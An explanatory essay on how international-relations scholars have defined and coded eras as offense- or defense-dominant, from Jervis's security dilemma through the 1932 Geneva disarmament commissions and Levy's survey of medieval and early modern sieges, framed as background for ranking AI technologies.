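# Was an Era Offense- or Defense-Dominant? Why Scholars Disagree, and What It Means for Ranking AI Technologies

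## What it means to call an era offense- or defense-dominant

In international relations, the offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Scholars use it to label weapons, wars and whole centuries. They call an era offense-dominant if conquest was fairly easy and defense-dominant if it rarely succeeded. Their labels often conflict. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked Europe as more offense-dominant in 1815–1913 than in 1648–1789. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, coded the years from 1816 to the end of the century as favoring defenders, except for 1856–1871, and gave the period before 1792 a middling code. The two political scientists drew on some of the same military histories, and Van Evera had read an earlier version of Fearon's paper.

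Offense-defense theory depends on these labels. In its simplest form, it claims that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Europe's great powers fought one another far less often between 1815 and 1913 than between 1648 and 1789. Fearon ranks the later period as more offense-dominant, so this is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Van Evera codes the calm stretches of the nineteenth century as defense-dominant, which fits the theory.

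People who rank AI technologies have adopted this vocabulary because they too want to know whether a system will help attackers or defenders more, and whether anyone can tell before its developers deploy it. The terms were already common in related debates, such as the one over cyber weapons that *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) mentions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has published a formal model of the balance, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*.

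Most authors use "dominant" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, and uses "offense dominant" for times when offense is easier than usual. Fearon, too, only compares one period with another. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, would reserve "dominance" for very large advantages, since the balance is a matter of degree, and suggests that nuclear weapons probably come closest.

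### Jervis's definition and his two questions

Much of the later work starts from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which Jervis, an American political scientist, asked why states that are all content with the status quo still arm against each other and sometimes fight. Part of the answer is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. No world government enforces promises between states, and a state that trusts its neighbor today cannot know who will govern there later.

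Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. By his definition, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

Within this definition, Jervis separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on offensive forces. The second is whether a state is better off attacking first or waiting to be attacked, given the forces both sides already have.

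How much a state must spend to offset its rival's spending determines whether an arms race dies out or escalates. Suppose, to put figures on Jervis's reasoning, that fifty cents restores the safety a state loses when its rival spends a dollar. If one side adds $100 million of arms, the other responds with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the race dies out after they have spent about $200 million in total. If restoring safety instead takes two dollars for each dollar the rival spends, the responses grow to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and keep doubling.

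Whether striking first brings an advantage shapes how states behave in a crisis. An enemy can destroy unprotected missiles and many kinds of bombers before they are used, so each side has a reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. Missiles in hardened silos are more likely to survive an attack, which removes much of that pressure.

Jervis thought the two answers often go together, but a definition can cover one without the other. Lynn-Jones points out that the cost-based measure of the balance Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed in 1998 leaves out first-move advantages. A coder using their measure could call an era defense-dominant even if Jervis would have seen strong reasons to strike first.

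For Jervis, technology and geography are the two main influences on the offense-defense balance. Geography makes it hard to label a whole era, because one label averages over many pairs of opponents, or dyads, in different positions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island and could watch small continental wars calmly, while Austria was surrounded by strong powers and had to treat every disturbance as a possible threat. Jervis judged the security dilemma acute for Austria and its neighbors in those years, but not for Britain.

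### Telling offensive forces from defensive ones

In Jervis's account, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Fortifications are the clearest example. Another is Russia's choice of a railway gauge broader than its neighbors', which hampered any attacker's supply trains, including Russia's own when it attacked. Mobile weapons are harder to classify because they can support both attack and defense. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield. Tanks led the German breakthrough of 1940, but a concentrated French armored reserve would have been the best way to cut it off.

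Jervis expected more from this distinction than from a balance that favors defense. A defensive advantage only eases the security dilemma, because making one side safer still makes the other somewhat less safe. When offensive and defensive forces differ in kind, a state can arm for protection without threatening anyone, and it gets warning when a neighbor starts to buy weapons for attack. Combining the distinction with the balance gives four situations, which Jervis called worlds.

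| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous world, with arms races and reasons to strike first. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it, comes close. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies. Most periods of history fit best here. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces differ visibly** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states get warning. | The safest world. Europe in 1900–1910 would have belonged here, had its leaders understood their weapons. |

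Jervis thus puts the years before the First World War in two opposite corners, one for how leaders imagined them and one for how he thinks they were. The second placement, in the safest corner, fits poorly with his remark elsewhere in the article that nobody could have told offensive and defensive forces apart in Europe for most of the time between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914.

Classifying weapons as offensive or defensive is different from judging the offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones grants that the classification is often difficult but argues that offense-defense theory does not depend on it. A scholar can ask how much an attacker must spend to conquer a neighbor without first deciding whether the tank is an offensive weapon.

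### War, arms races and alliances

The most general prediction, in Lynn-Jones's summary, is that war is more likely when offense has the advantage, and peace and cooperation are more likely when defense has it. Jervis expected wars in an offense-dominant world to be short, decisive and profitable for the winner, which tempts ambitious states and pushes frightened ones to move first. Van Evera lists ten ways easy conquest can lead to war. One is through surprise attack, which he illustrates with a first strike that turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. The strike gains the attacker little if conquest takes a superiority of three to one, because the attacker still cannot win, but it can decide the war if conquest takes only 1.5 to one.

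Arms races should also run faster when offense is strong. One reason is the arithmetic of matching a rival's spending. Another is that a short war leaves no time to mobilize an economy, so a state that could lose quickly must keep large forces ready in peacetime.

How quickly states expect a war to be decided also affects when they seek allies. Early in the war of 1870, Napoleon III thought he had plenty of time to bring Austria in on the French side. Governments that had watched him lose sought semi-permanent allies in advance, and Jervis expected such alliances to divide states into two camps. But when states are confident in defense, Van Evera notes, they do less to save each other, and an aggressor can more easily conquer them one at a time.

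Scholars dispute these predictions as well as the codes. Fearon argues that a strong offense can restrain leaders, because a war likely to end in total victory or total defeat puts their own rule at risk. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who made this argument. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, the welfare of states first falls and then rises as offense gains, so the worst position lies between the extremes. If that is right, whether a shift toward offense is forecast to help or harm states depends on where a coder places the era on the scale, and a code of "medium" may imply the worst outcome rather than a moderate one.

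### The balance leaders believed in

Governments also have to judge the balance, and those in Europe misjudged it in both directions within twenty-five years. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with fairly small losses, and observers expected the next war to be similar. Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* describes how armies glorified attack in the decades before 1914, while civilian elites and publics assumed that it had the advantage. Each side thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. But trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

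Britain and France learned that lesson and relied on it in 1939. They never seriously considered attacking in the west while the German army was fighting in Poland. Germany, which wanted to change Europe's borders, had spent its money and attention on ways to break a stalemate.

Scholars distinguish the actual balance, as historians later judge it, from the perceived balance, which is what leaders at the time believed. Van Evera codes both, and they diverge for 1890–1918, when the actual balance favored defenders but leaders believed it favored aggressors. He expects perceived offense dominance to produce the same dangers as actual offense dominance, because states that think offense is strong will act as if it were. He finds that war in Europe since 1789 followed the perceived balance closely and the actual balance only loosely.

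Beliefs about the offense-defense balance are often easier to document than the balance itself. Decision-makers sometimes stated their beliefs directly, and a scholar who relies on those statements doesn't have to assess all the weapons and terrain. But beliefs differ between countries and even between military services. In 1914 everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts made an attack on a fleet in harbor hopeless, so the navies prepared to defend while the armies prepared to advance. Before the Second World War, on Van Evera's reading, German leaders overestimated how far diplomacy favored an attacker, and the other powers overestimated how far weapons favored a defender. He treated the two errors as cancelling out and coded the overall belief as close to reality. Lynn-Jones objects that virtually every belief in that average was mistaken.

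### Levels of war

Military writers also distinguish the tactical level of war (a single battle), the operational level (a campaign), and the strategic level (the whole war). An advantage at one level need not carry over to the next. In the First World War, entrenched troops could stop most assaults, which gave defense a tactical advantage. But Germany had by then overrun part of France, so this advantage made it very hard for Britain and France to push the German army out. Strong defenses that an army can build quickly thus help an aggressor keep what it has seized.

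Aims and methods can differ as well. In 1799 the French government wanted only to keep the Revolution's earlier gains, a defensive aim for the war as a whole, but concluded that it had to launch a military offensive to do so. Egypt's air defenses in 1973 protected troops in battle, but the campaign they supported was an attack.

A label therefore means little unless the scholar using it specifies the level. Van Evera counts only strategic offense, which he defines as taking and holding territory. Two scholars could agree on every fact about the same battles and still assign opposite labels if one is describing the battlefield and the other the war as a whole.

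### Coding, and what agreement between coders can show

Coding a period or technology means putting it into a category under some rule, usually as offense-dominant, defense-dominant or something in between. Van Evera's rule combines military technology and doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy, weighted roughly as they are in standard histories. He calls the results "author's estimates". According to Lynn-Jones, many critics doubt that other scholars could reproduce them.

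Intercoder agreement is the extent to which independent judges code the same case the same way, and every measure needs it. If two informed people apply the same rule to the same century and code it differently, the code depends partly on the judge, and at least one of them is wrong. This test is fair only if both apply the same rule. Fearon excludes diplomacy from the offense-defense balance, while Van Evera includes it, so part of their disagreement over the nineteenth century is about what to measure.

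High agreement among judges does not make their codes correct. Most of Europe's generals and statesmen in 1914, for example, would have agreed that offense had the advantage on land. Judges who have read the same histories can repeat the same mistake, and those who know how a war ended may be inferring the balance from the outcome.

Lynn-Jones has sketched a possible repeatable measure of the offense-defense balance. Each year the US Army would stage a contest at its training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on existing conventional weapons and troops. The attacking commander's budget would rise until attacks succeeded at a set rate, say 70 or 90 percent of the time, and that budget would be the year's value for the balance. Lynn-Jones compares this to official figures for inflation and fuel economy, which rest on somewhat arbitrary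 conventions but can be compared from year to year. Different umpires following the same rules should get similar numbers, though the numbers would describe only one kind of battle on one piece of ground. Lynn-Jones concedes that they would be difficult to calculate for all past eras and could not be used to learn what leaders at the time believed.

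## 1932 to 1981: sorting weapons and periods without a shared definition

In February 1932, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, opened a disarmament conference in Geneva. Governments had nothing like Lynn-Jones's annual contest to go by. Several wanted to abolish the weapons most useful for attack, an approach they called qualitative disarmament, instead of bargaining over how many weapons of every kind each state could keep. In April, Hugh Gibson, acting chairman of the American delegation, proposed abolishing tanks and heavy mobile guns. According to a newspaper report, *10,000-Ton Limit*, he argued that security would return only when defense recovered the "superiority over aggression which the world formerly enjoyed".

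On April 22 the conference asked its land, naval and air commissions to select the weapons that were "most specifically offensive", most effective against national defense, or most threatening to civilians. Their reports, finished within seven weeks, appear in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932). None of the three agreed on a list of offensive weapons. A separate committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons agreed on what to include, but it relied mainly on the threat to civilians and hardly needed to decide what "offensive" meant.

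### What the commissions agreed on and what they disputed

The Naval Commission first had to settle what question it was answering. Some delegations wanted to identify weapons that would help an aggressor more than its victim in a sudden invasion. Others held that weapons could not be sorted this way, because every weapon is offensive in an aggressor's hands and defensive in its victim's. The commission concluded that nearly all naval weapons are both offensive and defensive, and that a purely technical test was very difficult, if not impossible, because the answer varied with each country's circumstances. It then reworded the question to ask which weapons are most likely to bring a state quick success if it adopts a policy of aggression or if it undertakes offensive operations. Delegations could choose which of the two situations to assume.

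The Land Commission made more progress on artillery, because its experts could agree on the guns and shells needed to destroy concrete fortifications. Destroying strong permanent fortifications, with about two meters of concrete, took guns of more than 320 mm firing shells of more than 500 kg. Against about one meter of concrete, guns of about 250 mm and shells of about 200 kg were enough. But the delegations could not agree on the caliber, between 100 and 250 mm, at which a gun began to threaten national defense. Some put the limit at about 100 mm, some at 155 and some at 220, while others thought that guns in this range helped a country's defense more than they threatened it.

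For most other weapons the commissions simply recorded the competing opinions.

| Weapon | Offensive | Offensive in some forms or conditions | Not specifically offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Italy, China | Germany, France, the Soviet Union and 14 others: above a certain tonnage and gun size | Britain, the United States, Japan, Australia |
| Aircraft carriers | Japan, Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union and 12 others | Britain, Australia, Argentina: depends on the aircraft aboard | The United States; France, leaving bombers aside |
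| Submarines | The United States, Brazil, the Soviet Union | Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and others: large ones. Italy, China: if battleships disappear | Japan, France, Poland; Britain, which called them a threat to civilians |
| Tanks | The United States, Germany, the Soviet Union | Britain: above 25 tons. France: from 70 tons | |
| Fortresses near a border | Germany | Italy: if the neighbor has none to match | Belgium, France |
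| Military aircraft | Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria, China, Turkey, the Soviet Union | Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and others: above a certain weight | |

Even fortresses, Jervis's clearest example of a purely defensive weapon, were in dispute. A fortress cannot move, but its guns may reach across the border. The Spanish delegation pointed out that a fortress also lets a state hold one sector with few troops and mass the rest elsewhere.

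In their statement on tanks, the French made two arguments that were hard to reconcile. They argued that only tanks of at least 70 tons could attack modern fortifications, so lighter tanks were no more offensive than other weapons. They also argued that very heavy tanks could serve as mobile fortresses inside a defended zone, so weight could not separate offensive tanks from defensive ones.

### Technical judgment and national interest

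The delegations' answers tended to match their needs. Britain, the United States and Japan had the three largest battle fleets, and all three said battleships were not offensive. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany submarines, tanks and military aircraft, and the German delegation argued that this list already showed which weapons were offensive, since the treaty was meant to leave Germany unable to attack. Germany's proposal to classify all military aviation as offensive lost by 22 votes to 7. Four of the seven votes in favor came from Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, whose peace treaties barred them from having air forces.

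Participants noticed this at the time. The Soviet delegation complained that the land experts were "only expressing the ideas and wishes of their respective delegations". In *500.A15A4 Land Armaments/91*, a telegram that reached Washington on May 31, Gibson blamed politics for the experts' failure to separate tanks from armored cars. According to Gibson, the defeated powers wanted to abolish every arm they had lost, France wanted no limits on mechanized warfare, and Britain wanted to protect its lighter vehicles, while Poland and Bulgaria feared losing their means of defense against the Soviet Union.

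Gibson's own government did much the same. According to the State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarizes the delegation's correspondence, Washington was ready to give up tanks, poison gas and mobile land guns above 155 mm, but the War Department was "unalterably opposed" to any limit on the caliber of coastal guns. Officials would accept the abolition of bombers only if submarines were abolished too. They also told the delegation to discourage attempts to treat ships and aircraft like the land weapons on its list.

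This pattern of opinions alone cannot separate bias from honest judgments about different pairs of countries, because a country's interests usually coincide with its real weaknesses. A light aircraft that could not harm the United States could bomb Budapest, which lay close to Hungary's border, and Hungary had no air defenses. For Hungary and its neighbors, classifying such aircraft as offensive may have been right.

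The dispute over aircraft carriers is more telling, because the United States and Japan disagreed about a fact: what carriers could do against a coast with its own air force. The American delegation said a carrier's aircraft were too few and too limited to be effective against such a coast. The Japanese delegation said carriers let a fleet operate near one and were well suited to surprise attack. In December 1941, Japan's carriers made a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, where American aircraft were stationed ashore.

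The conference never resolved these disputes. In June 1932 President Hoover proposed abolishing tanks, large mobile guns and bombers but cutting battleships by only a third. In July more than forty states accepted a resolution that promised limits on heavy land artillery. The newspaper report *Armaments Problem* explains that Germany and the Soviet Union voted against it because they thought it did not go far enough. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference never produced a disarmament treaty.

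### Mobility, striking power and protection

*The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle, 1989) recounts that Basil Liddell Hart, a British strategist and journalist, also classified weapons as offensive or defensive, basing his categories on the deadlock of the First World War. He counted the machine guns and fortifications that caused the deadlock as defensive, and anything that weakened them as offensive. Tanks were offensive because they could withstand machine-gun fire, heavy guns because they could destroy trenches, and aircraft because they could fly over them. Anti-tank and anti-aircraft guns were defensive because they restored the machine gun's power.

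Critics replied that a defender also needs tanks, to drive an invader out. Liddell Hart answered in July 1932 that if nobody can invade, nobody needs to counterattack. This argument holds only if abolition is complete and the remaining weapons stop every invasion. An aggressor that hides some tanks, or breaks through by numbers, leaves the defender without the means to recover its land. Liddell Hart was also inconsistent, since he often recommended a defense built on counterattack.

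J. F. C. Fuller, a British general and early advocate of tank warfare, wrote in 1932 that it was meaningless to call individual weapons aggressive, although Biddle notes that much of Fuller's own work did so. Fuller also expected any such label to become outdated, because each successful weapon gives opponents a reason to find a counter, and the advantage shifts back and forth. He thought that tanks had made offense the stronger form of war again, but that fortified zones would eventually slow mechanized armies until they were as immobile as the armies of 1914–1918.

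By 1941 there were enough of these schemes to fill a book, Marion William Boggs's *Attempts to Define and Limit "Aggressive" Armament in Diplomacy and Strategy*. A year later the American political scientist Quincy Wright published *A Study of War*, which also discussed how particular properties of weapons help attackers or defenders. Writers usually held that mobility and striking power favored the offense, because an attacker has to reach the enemy and break its positions, and that protection favored the defense.

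Each of these rules has exceptions. Trucks are mobile, but Liddell Hart argued in 1937 that they helped defenders more, since they could rush machine guns and engineers to a threatened point. Armor is protection, but a tank's armor protects advancing soldiers. Striking power destroys forts, but it also destroys troops on their way to attack them. A coder who classifies weapons by their properties must still decide how an army will use each weapon, and against what.

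Liddell Hart's judgment of the overall balance also changed with his politics. In the 1920s he expected quick, mobile campaigns. By the later 1930s he thought defense had grown stronger than in the First World War, partly because armies had more machine guns and proportionally fewer tanks and heavy guns. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom Biddle cites, argued that Liddell Hart changed his mind because he wanted to keep the British army off the Continent, and France could hold out alone if defense was strong enough.

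### The dispute over range

Wright counted range in the defense's favor, while Fuller treated it as the dominant trait of an offensive weapon.

The case for Wright's view is that an attacker has to cross open ground while a defender can wait. Infantry advancing at 100 meters a minute would be under fire for two minutes against weapons that reach 200 meters, and for ten minutes against weapons that reach 1,000 meters. If both armies have the same rifle, the longer range helps the side that can lie still behind cover and shoot, which is usually the defender.

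Fuller reasoned from how an army combines its weapons. The weapon with the longest range can open fire first, and the others can then move up under its cover. An attacker whose guns outrange a fort's can shell it from beyond the reach of its guns, and the fort cannot move away. The Land Commission had reasoned similarly in 1932, when it agreed unanimously that artillery's offensive capacity grows with its power and range.

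Wright and Fuller assume different situations. In Wright's, both sides can have the same weapon and the attacker must close the distance. In Fuller's, one side outranges the other and need not come close until its bombardment has taken effect. Coastal artillery shows that range alone is a poor guide to whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. The American delegation in Geneva wanted coastal guns to match the caliber of any naval gun that might fire on them. A gun on a ship off an enemy's coast and a gun on the shore would then have the same range, and only their positions and missions would suggest coding them differently.

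### Judging by results

Wright also proposed a way to classify a whole period without examining its weapons one by one. In what he called a "historical audit," a scholar asks whether violence, given the military technology of the time, proved a useful instrument of political change. Offense was stronger if dissatisfied states generally got what they wanted by going to war, and defense was stronger if they generally failed.

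The audit replaces guesses about weapons with a record of what happened. But technology is only one reason states win wars. Bismarck's Prussia wanted to change the map and succeeded in three wars between 1864 and 1871, so the audit would code those years as offense-dominant. Prussia might also have won through better staff work, larger numbers at the decisive point, or the diplomacy that kept its enemies apart. The audit counts all of these as offensive power. It also provides little evidence when a strong defense, or fear of it, keeps states from fighting, and it cannot be used to classify a new weapon before anyone has used it.

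George Quester's *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) is a long history that considers both the properties of weapons and their results in war. In Biddle's summary, Quester thought technology mainly determined the balance. He thought weapons favor offense if they promote mobility or if an army cannot keep them in action for long, and favor defense if they are tied to the terrain. A large enough numerical advantage could still create an offensive threat when technology favored the defender.

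Quester made the usual prediction that offensive advantage makes war more likely and defensive advantage favors peace, and added that offense builds empires while defense preserves independence. He allowed for exceptions at the extremes. Overwhelming offense might bring peace under a single conqueror, and overwhelming defense might break a society into isolated fragments, as in feudal Europe. A history of this kind needs separate evidence for the balance and for its consequences. If a scholar codes an era as offense-dominant because an empire arose in it, they can't also use that era as evidence that offense produces empires.

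### Judging by cost

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) turned to cost but used two different comparisons. In one, a shift toward offense means an attacker needs fewer resources than before to overcome the defense. In the other, offense is superior if conquering a territory costs less than the territory is worth, and defense is superior if it costs more.

Gilpin's two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a kingdom wants a neighboring province that has a silver mine. Conquest would cost 400 million crowns, and the province is worth 500 million. Then new siege guns cut the cost to 300 million, but the mine runs out and the province's value falls to 200 million. By Gilpin's first comparison, the balance has moved toward offense because conquest costs less than before. By his second, it has moved from offense to defense because conquest now costs more than the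 province is worth.

The cost of overcoming the defense is more useful for judging weapons, while the value of the territory is more useful for predicting whether a greedy state will attack. But value can change without any military change. If miners struck silver again, a coder who used value would classify the same armies and guns as favoring offense. Value is also hard to determine for a frightened state, which may want the province as a buffer. The buffer is worth more when attack is easy, so the coder needs to know the offense-defense balance to calculate the value that is supposed to define it. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy criticized the whole literature for using contradictory definitions of this kind.

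## 1984: Levy compares eight centuries of codings

In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, Levy also asked whether these contradictions mattered in practice. Historians who meant different things by offensive superiority might still have reached the same verdict on each century, just as two doctors who define an illness differently may still diagnose it in the same patients. If so, later researchers could use that verdict as a measurement.

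Levy collected what military historians and theorists, including Wright and Quester, had written about the Western state system from about 1200 onward. He compared their views on whether attack or defense had the advantage in each period. In effect, he treated each author as a coder and looked for intercoder agreement, although the authors had never worked from a common rule.

| Period | Code | How far the authorities agreed | Usual reasons |
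|---|---|---|---|
| 1200–1450 | Defense | Consensus | Castles and town walls outlasted most besiegers |
| 1450–1525 | Offense | Consensus | Siege guns could break medieval walls |
| 1525–1650 | Disputed | Split between offense and defense | Some stressed artillery, others the new fortresses that could resist it |
| 1650–1740 | Defense | Nearly all for defense | Strong fortresses and slow campaigns of siege |
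| 1740–1789 | Disputed | Split between offense and defense | Frederick the Great of Prussia attacked successfully, but with much the same weapons as his enemies |
| 1789–1815 | Offense | Consensus | Mass armies and Napoleon's way of using them |
| 1815–1850 | None | Few judged the period | Few wars between great powers |
| 1850–1925 | Defense | Most historians for defense; many leaders before 1914 believed the opposite | Rifles, machine guns and trenches |
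| 1930–1945 | Offense | Most historians for offense; many leaders in the 1930s expected defense to prevail | Tanks and aircraft |

### The count for 1495–1945

Levy then added up the years from 1495, his starting date for the modern great-power system, to 1945. The authorities agreed on an offensive advantage for 55 of these 450 years and on a defensive advantage for at most 130, which left at least 265 years uncertain. The sums below round 1789 up to 1790.

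| Category | Periods | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed offense | 1495–1525, 1790–1815 | 30 + 25 = 55 |
| Agreed defense | 1650–1740, 1850–1890 | 90 + 40 = 130 |
| Uncertain | 1525–1650, 1740–1790, 1815–1850, 1890–1945 | 125 + 50 + 35 + 55 = 265 |

On these figures, scholars had a settled code for only 41 percent of the modern period. But Levy's uncertain years fall into three groups. The authorities contradicted one another about 1525–1650 and 1740–1790, a total of 175 years. Few of them discussed the 35 years after 1815. For the remaining 55 years, 1890–1945, most historians agreed with each other, but their view conflicted with what leaders believed at the time.

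Scholars therefore disagree, in the strict sense, about roughly two-thirds of the uncertain years, or 39 percent of all 450 years. If only the historians' verdicts count, 1890–1925 is defensive and 1930–1945 is offensive. The years agreed to be defensive then rise to 165 and those agreed to be offensive to 70, together 52 percent of the period.

Levy had a reason to leave 1890–1945 among the uncertain years, because a theory about why leaders choose war has to account for the balance they perceived as well as the actual one. But the leaders' mistakes are irrelevant to the narrower question of whether scholars can code an era consistently. Whether leaders before 1914 could have known better is also a separate question.

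The disputed share also depends on the starting date. Starting in 1200 instead of 1495 would add 295 years on which the authorities agreed, reducing the share from 39 to 23 percent. That drop would be weak evidence of wider agreement, because one shared opinion about 250 years of castles is not 250 separate observations. Counting periods instead of years gives six with a consensus or near-consensus among historians, two with a dispute, and one that few had judged.

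Levy's figure for defense is a maximum because some of the agreed years are less certain than the totals suggest. The period from 1850 to 1890 includes Bismarck's quick victories, which would count as offensive successes in Wright's historical audit. Armies also became much more mobile in these years, while breech-loading rifles gave them more firepower. Fearon uses this case to show how hard it is to combine several inventions into one verdict, since a coder must decide whether mobility or firepower mattered more.

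The years after 1815 are also hard to code, because a period with few wars is not necessarily defense-dominant. Fearon suggests that European leaders may have tacitly kept their forces small because they had seen how well mass armies could attack. If so, the peace was a reaction to a strong offense.

The offensive code for 1930–1945 also depends on how armies used their weapons. Tanks are supposed to have given attackers an advantage in the 1930s, yet many analysts thought the defense was stronger on the NATO–Warsaw Pact front in the 1970s and 1980s, where both sides had thousands of tanks. Fearon's explanation is that few military leaders outside Germany understood in the 1930s what tanks could do. If every army had used tanks well, they might have favored defenders from the start.

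### Artillery against fortresses

The years from 1525 to 1650 make up 125 of the 175 years on which Levy's authorities contradicted one another. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far new fortresses cancelled the advantage that guns had given attackers in sieges.

Before guns, a besieger usually had to starve the defenders out. In an early fourteenth-century military treatise, Pierre Dubois reckoned that a castle could hardly be taken within a year and that taking it cost more than the conquest was worth. By Gilpin's second comparison, his account describes a defense-dominant world. Early cannon changed little. English guns battered Rouen in 1418, but the town held out for nearly six months, until its people were starving.

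Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, traces the change that followed to several improvements between about 1400 and 1430. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from between 1 and 1.5 times the diameter of the ball to at least three times, so the exploding powder pushed the ball for longer and it left the gun faster. With longer barrels, gunners also no longer had to seal each shot with wet mud and wait for it to dry. Powder makers began to form gunpowder into grains, which burned more quickly than the loose mixture. Cheaper iron and more practiced smiths cut the price of cannon by about a third.

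Sieges became shorter as guns improved. Harfleur resisted an English army for more than three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French in 1449 after seventeen days of bombardment. At Blaye in 1451, French guns brought down much of the town wall in five days. The two sieges of Harfleur do not isolate the effect of better guns, because the attackers were different and the English had brought a fairly weak siege train. Rogers draws broader evidence from a contemporary English list of a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450. Five of the strongpoints he names had earlier fallen only after long sieges.

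The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that an enemy could hardly dispossess a ruler when sieges were slow and uncertain, but that once armies had effective cannon, a ruler who lost control of the open country also lost the state.

Rogers dates the reversal to about 1430, some twenty years before Levy's offensive period begins. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, also places the first guns that could smash walls in the 1430s. But other historians deny that cannon changed the balance between attackers and fortifications at all. Rogers replies that people who lived through these sieges thought otherwise, and the siege records he assembles support them. Still, historians disagree even about years in which Levy found agreement that offense was dominant.

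The label "defensive" for the long period before 1450 fits sieges better than battles. According to Rogers, heavy cavalry decided the major battles of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries by charging, while foot soldiers mostly formed a wall for the horsemen to assemble behind. In the fourteenth century the advantage moved to infantry who stood their ground. At Crécy in 1346, English archers and dismounted men-at-arms defeated a French force about three times as large. A coder who looked only at battlefields would therefore split Levy's first period into an offensive part and a defensive one, although castles remained hard to take throughout.

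Engineers responded to the siege gun with low, thick walls of earth and masonry set behind ditches. Angular bastions projected from these walls, so defenders could fire along the face of the fortress at anyone who reached it. Rogers argues that such fortresses restored the superiority of the strategic defensive between the 1520s and the 1540s, and that armies again fought fewer battles. Parker also dates fortresses that could withstand the new guns to the 1520s. On their account, Levy's disputed period should be coded as defensive, perhaps with a transition at the beginning.

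Other historians have reasons to question that code. Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, argues that between 1540 and 1640 a fortress protected its owner only if a field army could relieve the garrison. France and Spain could afford such armies, but the smaller Italian princes could not. They built citadels anyway, partly for prestige, at places such as Piacenza, Casale-Monferrato and Pinerolo. Because a strong citadel with no army behind it was valuable and easy to capture, French and Spanish troops moved into these places pre-emptively, often to keep the other power out.

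The same fortress could therefore have different effects in different pairs of states. A well-supported fortress could slow an invasion between France and Spain, but between either of them and an Italian duke, it could give the stronger state a reason to strike first. A coder might still favor defense when using Jervis's first question, about how much a state must spend to offset a rival's spending, but the same Italian citadels would look offensive under his second question, about the value of moving first.

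Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, reached a different result for the first of the disputed decades. He wanted to explain why Europe remained equally unstable between 1495 and 1559 even though the number of leading powers changed. According to Fearon's summary, Hopf found that the offense-defense balance varied little between 1495–1521 and 1521–1559, and he thought this explained the steady frequency of war. If the new fortresses had transformed the balance by the 1540s, the second period should look more defensive.

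But besides fortresses and guns, Hopf's balance includes strategic beliefs and the "cumulativity" of power resources, meaning how far a conqueror can use what it has taken to gain more. His finding is thus compatible with a real change in siege warfare, provided the other components did not change with it. For the later decades, a coder would also have to weigh the fortresses against changes in armies, since Parker dates the growth of field armies to the 1540s and volley fire by musketeers to the 1590s.

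These historians disagree less about the effect of fortifications than the table's split between offense and defense implies. Rogers and Parker describe what a wall could withstand, Parrott describes what its owner could defend, and Hopf describes a political system. Coding sieges separately, and each dyad separately, would settle more of the dispute over 1525–1650 than asking more historians about the whole period.

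### Frederick and Napoleon

Nearly all the authorities Levy cites agreed that defense was stronger between 1650 and 1740, but fortresses still fell in those years. The French captured Namur, in what is now Belgium, in 1692, and their enemies took it back in 1695. The argument for coding the period as defensive is that such gains took enormous effort. When a French army came to relieve Namur in 1695, about a quarter of a million soldiers stood within two hours' march of the town.

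But a standing army that a government had to pay from the treasury at home could live largely by plunder abroad. Before his war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV remarked that it would be "more convenient" to send his army into Spanish territory than to feed it at his own subjects' expense. Fearon counts this as favoring offense because it lowered the cost of attacking relative to defending. A definition based on costs might therefore make this period look less defense-dominant than one based on the strength of walls.

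Authorities disagree about the era of Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786, because he attacked often and well even though weapons had hardly changed. He seized the province of Silesia from Austria in 1740 and kept it. At Leuthen in 1757 he defeated an Austrian army roughly twice the size of his own by marching across its front and massing his troops against one flank. Authors who concentrated on these campaigns saw a revival of the offensive. Others saw the same slow warfare as before, and could cite the French marshal Maurice de Saxe, who complained in the 1740s of a "rage for sieges."

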